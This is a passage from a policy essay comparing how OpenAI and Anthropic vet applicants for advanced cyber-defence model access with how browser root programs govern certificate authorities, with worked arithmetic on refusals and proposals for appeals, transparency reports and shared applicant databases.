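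It is unclear whether either company has refused any open-source maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after software that anyone may use. Maintainers may apply to both programs, and both companies offer them help that doesn't depend on Red or Specialized access. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations in April, and in August it announced $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched free security scans for open-source projects that want them. OpenAI offers $1 billion in Daybreak credits for defenders, according to its *Daybreak* page, but applying through its form for maintainers, nonprofits and critical infrastructure operators guarantees neither funding nor model access.

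Scans may suit many maintainers better than access would, since maintainers wouldn't need to be vetted or know how to use the models. But they would still need time to confirm and fix whatever a scan finds. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, yet Anthropic admitted in October that it had not achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### Governments as reviewers and applicants

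The US government helps vet applicants for Anthropic's highest tier. Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", and in October it said it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. Anthropic doesn't name the agency, describe what the agency checks or say who decides if the two disagree. An applicant who is turned down may not know whether the company or the government objected.

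OpenAI describes no comparable government role in choosing businesses or individuals. Contractors may use its separate track for government work only to support an approved government mission, a government's own systems, or infrastructure that a government has validated, so a government can influence which private infrastructure qualifies. OpenAI also gave an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to American and British government institutes, but SecurityBrief UK describes their task as evaluating the model and its safeguards, not choosing who could use it.

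Other governments cannot be sure of getting access at all. Mythos set off emergency responses at central banks and intelligence agencies while Anthropic decided who could use it, according to the title of a 2026 piece by Mozur and Satariano listed in the *'Claude Mythos AI' directory*. By June, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had reportedly received access. OpenAI announced partnerships that month with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

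In 2026, US export controls made Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, temporarily unavailable even to customers in Anthropic's program. After the government gave its approval, Anthropic restored the model for "a set of US organizations". It is unclear how the government or Anthropic chose that set, or when vetted organisations in other countries regained access.

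## Would the same discretion suit the vetting of AI cyber defenders?

AI developers have a stronger case than root programs for cutting off access without notice, but a weaker case for refusing applicants without explanation or appeal. A vetted user who turns out to be an attacker can do damage within hours, and suspending that user does not stop any websites from working. However, a mistaken refusal may leave a genuine defender's systems exposed, and outsiders have almost no records they could use to detect the mistake.

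### Proposals for governing access

It is unclear whether anyone has published a detailed comparison between root programs and the vetting of AI cyber defenders. In a 2026 paper for Aspen Digital, Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at Comcast, the American cable company, instead compare early access to AI models with coordinated vulnerability disclosure. In that process, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix. The rules are public even though the flaws stay secret for a while, and Garg and colleagues argue that this openness made fixes faster.

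They want similar public rules on who is eligible for advanced access, what participants must do, how access widens, who coordinates it and who writes the rules. Without such rules, they argue, a company that gets no access has to guess whether the reason was "risk, relevance, or relationships". Comcast is a plausible applicant, so it has an interest in the answer. One of the four, Noopur Davis, also sits on the board of Entrust, though the paper doesn't mention root programs.

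Root programs are arguably a closer precedent than the rules for disclosing software flaws. A researcher who reports a flaw already knows about it, so disclosure rules mostly govern timing. A root program and an AI developer both must decide which strangers to trust with a power that could harm other people.

Most of the other proposals also call for clearer rules, but they disagree about who should make the decisions. *Cybersecurity Professionals First*, a September 2026 paper from the software trade group BSA, describes current access as "ad hoc decisions by individual developers", while accepting that this has let developers move quickly. BSA proposes a voluntary partnership between government and industry that would judge applicants on trustworthiness, technical ability and the good they could do. The partnership would publish its criteria and give "a clear explanation for denying access",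 but the framework doesn't include an appeal.

In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), Louise Marie Hurel asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if the tiers exclude them. Hurel favours standards that all developers share, partly because a developer negotiating alone with a government has little power to resist its demands. *Glasswing exposed a governance gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that an American company's idea of a credible defender will favour systems that Americans use, and that an outside body should make these decisions.

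The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026), by contrast, argues that a federal approval step would delay tools that defenders need. It praises Project Glasswing for giving a model directly to the organisations that could fix their own software, but concedes that Glasswing's "club governance structure needs to evolve".

Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism by publishing the evidence it wants for each tier. The proposals are still relevant to what happens after an applicant submits that evidence.

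### Differences that matter

The table is an original comparison based on the published rules of both kinds of program.

| Point | Root programs | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum criteria | Public, with a shared minimum for all CAs | Public in part; each company writes its own |
| Outside audit | Independent auditors examine every CA | No general requirement for an audit of how defenders use the models |
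| Reasons for refusal | Google and Microsoft promise none; Apple's duty is not established | None promised |
| Notice of withdrawal | Often weeks or months; none in an emergency | No minimum period |
| Staged withdrawal | Phase-out dates and limits by purpose | Lower tiers exist, but no published scale of penalties |
| Appeal | No independent appeal known | No independent appeal; some applicants may reapply |
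| Commercial interest | All three vendors also run CAs | Both companies sell to the organisations they vet |

Advance notice matters much less for AI access than for certificates. Root programs give it mainly so that websites can replace their certificates. When a developer suspends a security firm's access, the firm's clients may lose a service halfway through a test, but nothing they already have stops working. A month's notice would also give a malicious user a month to look for flaws and write exploits.

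An AI developer also has more ways than a browser to respond to weak suspicion. *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?* complains that browsers either trust a CA fully or don't trust it at all. Browsers can also phase out trust in a CA, but they do lack milder penalties. An AI developer could move a suspect user from exploit development to a tier that allows malware analysis, and then investigate. A hospital's security team would still have some help during the investigation.

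The argument for keeping criteria secret is also stronger here, but only for some criteria. If a developer reveals which patterns of use trigger an investigation, attackers can avoid those patterns. Publishing a requirement for a recent CVE credit helps attackers much less, because they still have to earn the credit or steal someone's identity. Some published requirements are easier to get around. For example, an attacker could buy a company that has been registered for more than a year. A developer can therefore publish what evidence it requires and keep its methods of detecting fraud private.

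Outsiders can check far less of what an AI cyber defender does after approval than of what a CA does. Public logs let anyone look for certificates that a CA should not have issued, even years later. Records of model use are private and usually short-lived. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers some customers zero retention. For models on Google's cloud, the monitoring periods are 60 or 90 days, depending on the model and its use.

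Developers could not simply publish these records, because a security firm's requests may describe unfixed flaws in its clients' systems. If a developer suspends a firm in March and the firm complains in September, the evidence may also be gone. The developer would need to preserve the relevant records when it suspends a firm, and let a trusted outsider read them. *Beyond Training*'s measures for governing AI include giving regulators or auditors access to logs under documented procedures.

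CAs also face checks that no single vendor controls, such as the Baseline Requirements, which even Google says it cannot waive. *What Does CPA Canada Have to Do With the WebPKI Anyway?* explains that such standards have much effect only once they are turned into rules an auditor can test. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such shared minimum, so either could waive a requirement for a favoured customer and break only its own rules.

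AI developers lack a commercial restraint that Google and Microsoft face as operators of root programs. *Another Sleeping Giant* found that Google's CA accounted for 8.88% of unexpired certificates in 2025 and Microsoft's for 3.45%. Each company could therefore gain by excluding a rival CA from its root program, but its own CA needs the other vendors' trust. OpenAI doesn't need Anthropic's approval for anything comparable.

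An AI developer also earns money from the customers it admits, which could make it too generous to a bank with a large contract and too strict with a two-person firm. Some applicants may compete with the developer's own security products. For this reason, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the research organisation Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that a third party could run the vetting.

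Competition between AI developers gives applicants a second chance that a CA refused by Chrome does not have. Anthropic, for example, accepted the security researcher whom OpenAI's system had rejected.

### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose admitting a genuine defender brings a gain of B, and admitting an attacker causes a loss of L. If the chance that an applicant is an attacker is p, the expected value of admission is (1 − p)B − pL. The developer should refuse when this is negative, which happens when p exceeds B/(B + L).

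With B = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity. At these values, a developer should refuse an applicant who is 95% likely to be honest, because a 5% chance of losing 50 outweighs a 95% chance of gaining 1.

Suppose 1,000 people and firms apply. Most have strong evidence of who they are and what they do, but 200 have thin evidence. Those 200 might be freelancers, or firms too new to have references.

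| Applicants | Genuine defenders | Attackers | Chance that one is an attacker | Value of admitting them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 with strong evidence | 796 | 4 | 0.5% | 796 − 200 = 596 |
| 200 with thin evidence | 190 | 10 | 5% | 190 − 500 = −310 |

The developer admits the first group and refuses the second. It has reasoned correctly from what it knows, but it has turned away 190 of the 986 genuine defenders (19%) to stop ten attackers. If the chance that an applicant in the second group was an attacker were just above the threshold, the developer would turn away nearly 50 defenders for each attacker it stopped.

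An appeal that brings in better evidence can recover many of them. Suppose the developer asks the 200 for something new, such as a client who will confirm their work by phone, and that 80% of the genuine defenders can provide it but only 10% of the attackers can fake it. Then 152 defenders and one attacker pass. The chance that a given member of this group is an attacker is about 0.7%, well below the threshold, and admitting them all is worth 152 − 50 = 102.

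The result depends on how hard the evidence is to fake. If four of the ten attackers could produce a convincing client, admitting everyone who passed would be worth 152 − 200 = −48, so the appeal would do harm. The break-even point is about three attackers. An appeal that only lets people restate their case would not get anyone admitted, because the developer would have no reason to change its estimate.

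Anthropic's process already works a little like this. AppSec Santa reported a quick approval in which an automatic filter first stopped the work because it looked dangerous, and a slower review then weighed the person's identity, public work and purpose. Anthropic can also consult identity records that Persona holds for it, and it lists reviewing an appeal as one reason to do so. This suggests that it could re-examine a disputed case.

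An appeal doesn't help people who never receive a decision. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) studied an automated identity check for consumer credit that required both a mobile number and an email address. About one in nine applicants had only one that worked, and the system could not approve them, however creditworthy they were. A freelance researcher is in a similar position if the access tier they need isn't open to individuals, and so is someone whose passport the software cannot read.

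### Whose gains and losses count

The threshold assumes that the developer weighs everyone's gains and losses. But if an approved user attacks a hospital, the developer will probably be blamed, whereas few people will hear about a flaw that a refused defender would have found. Suppose the developer counts the full loss of 50 but only a tenth of the gain. Its threshold then falls from 2% to 0.2%, and it would refuse even the 800 applicants with strong evidence. A lucrative contract, on the other hand, biases the developer toward approving large customers. Outsiders would not see either bias if the developer never has to explain its decisions.

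Admitting an attacker also does less harm as other models catch up. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the strongest models by about eight months. Their *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) describes restricted access as a way to gain time, and warns that defenders must use that time to fix their systems. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China either has comparable models already or will have them in slightly less than a year.

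If L fell from 50 to 10, the threshold would rise to about 9%. Admitting the 200 people with thin evidence would then be worth 190 − 100 = 90, and the developer should admit them without an appeal. A refusal that was right in January could be wrong by autumn, even if the applicant hasn't changed. In a related recommendation, BSA says its partnership should promptly release systems from restrictions once similar ones are widely available.

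Close monitoring also lowers L. If a developer can spot an attacker after a few requests, it can admit more applicants it has doubts about. A root program can monitor less closely, because it sees the certificates a CA issues but not how its staff work. Monitoring can still be too slow, since an attacker who needs only one exploit may have it before anyone reviews the alert.

The gain from admitting a defender also varies. An engineer who protects a regional water system may prevent far more harm than one who tests a shop's website. With B = 10 and L = 50, the threshold is about 17%. But the organisations with the most to gain often have the least evidence to offer. *Asymmetry by Design* gives high priority to critical organisations with weak security, such as some energy companies, but also recommends that every participant have at least moderately mature security and a record of resolving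 incidents. To partly resolve this conflict, it proposes that specialist firms use the models on behalf of weaker organisations.

Website owners can switch to another CA, but a refused defender may have no equal substitute for the model. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reported in July 2026 that some security teams switch to open models after repeated refusals from commercial ones. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, told the site that the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models. These teams still get some help, but the developer of the commercial model can no longer see what they do.

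Independent researchers are also likely to lose access early when a new model increases the risks, according to *Asymmetry by Design*, because they are numerous and hard to supervise. Excluding them may be the right decision for a dangerous model, but it makes the lack of an appeal more harmful, because the same people will tend to be excluded each time.

### Designs between secrecy and open review

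A developer could suspend a user first and explain later, so it could still act quickly when necessary. Google did much the same when it blocked eMudhra's weak keys. However, a temporary suspension could last too long.

The export controls on Mythos 5 in June 2026 show how disruptive even a short loss of access can be. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off every customer to comply, and two weeks passed before the government allowed even a limited return. The dispute was about the models, so customers lost access whether or not they had done anything wrong.

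A developer that suspends someone should therefore commit to giving its reasons by a set deadline, perhaps within three working days. If it misses the deadline, it could restore the person's access at a lower tier while it finishes. The developer would have to assign staff to meet these deadlines, and would give a general reason, such as "signs of a stolen account", without describing how it noticed.

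Giving reasons confidentially would help refused applicants most. At present, they may not even know they have been refused. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, the researcher reported trying four or five times because the page kept suggesting a retry and never mentioned a denial. An applicant told that the company's registration was too recent would have known to wait or find other evidence. Reviewers could give such reasons quickly by choosing from a standard list.

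Giving applicants private reasons reveals some information about the vetting, because an attacker could submit several false applications and learn from each answer. A developer can limit this by naming only missing items from its published criteria and giving no detail when it suspects fraud. An honest applicant whom it wrongly suspects would then still not know the reason. Because the reasons are private, the public also can't see whether the developer treats similar applicants alike.

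Published totals would help and would barely slow anyone down. Each quarter, a developer could report how many people applied to each tier, how many it refused, the general reasons, and how many refusals it later reversed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that AI companies publish a register of their decisions, which it says would give competitors "governance information rather than capability information". One company could start publishing without waiting for the others.

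A high refusal rate is hard to interpret because it might mean that many criminals applied. The number of reversals is more useful. If a developer reverses a third of the refusals it reconsiders, its first check is probably missing evidence that it could have requested earlier. For a tier with few applicants, the developer might have to combine figures from several quarters so that nobody could identify the applicants.

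An independent reviewer could correct individual mistakes. A refusal would stand during the review, so the applicant might wait another week or two, but the delay would add no risk of misuse. In the worked example, 200 reviews produce a net gain of 102, so they are worthwhile if each costs less than about half the value of admitting one defender. The developer could save money by sending the reviewer only cases near the threshold.

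This design gives up more secrecy than the others so far, because the reviewer has to see the evidence of suspected fraud and perhaps the logs. The reviewer would also need a reason to care about both kinds of error, because if people blame it only for the attackers it lets in, it will become as cautious as the developer. A government agency might be especially prone to such caution, and the Internet Governance Project's worry about slow federal approval would apply to it too. Hurel acknowledges that shared standards take time, but suggests that developers start with basic disclosures and published criteria and settle formal standards later.

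A shared applicant database has the most obvious precedent, because CAs already put their audits and ownership details in the CCADB. AI developers could start with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange information about threats through it, according to the Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. With a shared database, a small firm could prove its identity and qualifications once, and an attacker whom one developer had caught would find it harder to try another.

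Such a database could also spread mistakes. If two developers made independent errors at the rate in the worked example, each would refuse 19% of genuine defenders, but only about 4% would be refused by both. A second attempt would also raise attackers' chance of getting in somewhere from 29% to 49%. If the developers shared their verdicts, both groups would lose that second chance. The errors are probably not fully independent even now, because OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona.

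The database would also be valuable to thieves, since it would list the people who can use the strongest hacking tools. Companies might stop contributing to it. The Internet Governance Project describes a US government system for sharing cyber threat data in which participation fell 65% from its 2020 peak. By 2024, one private platform supplied 89% of the public collection.

Developers could avoid some of these problems by sharing evidence instead of verdicts. With the applicant's consent, the database would record that a firm exists, that its testers hold the certificates they claim, and when someone last checked. Each developer would still decide for itself whether to approve the applicant. Developers could separately exchange warnings about proven misuse, and tell the person concerned unless that would help an attacker escape.
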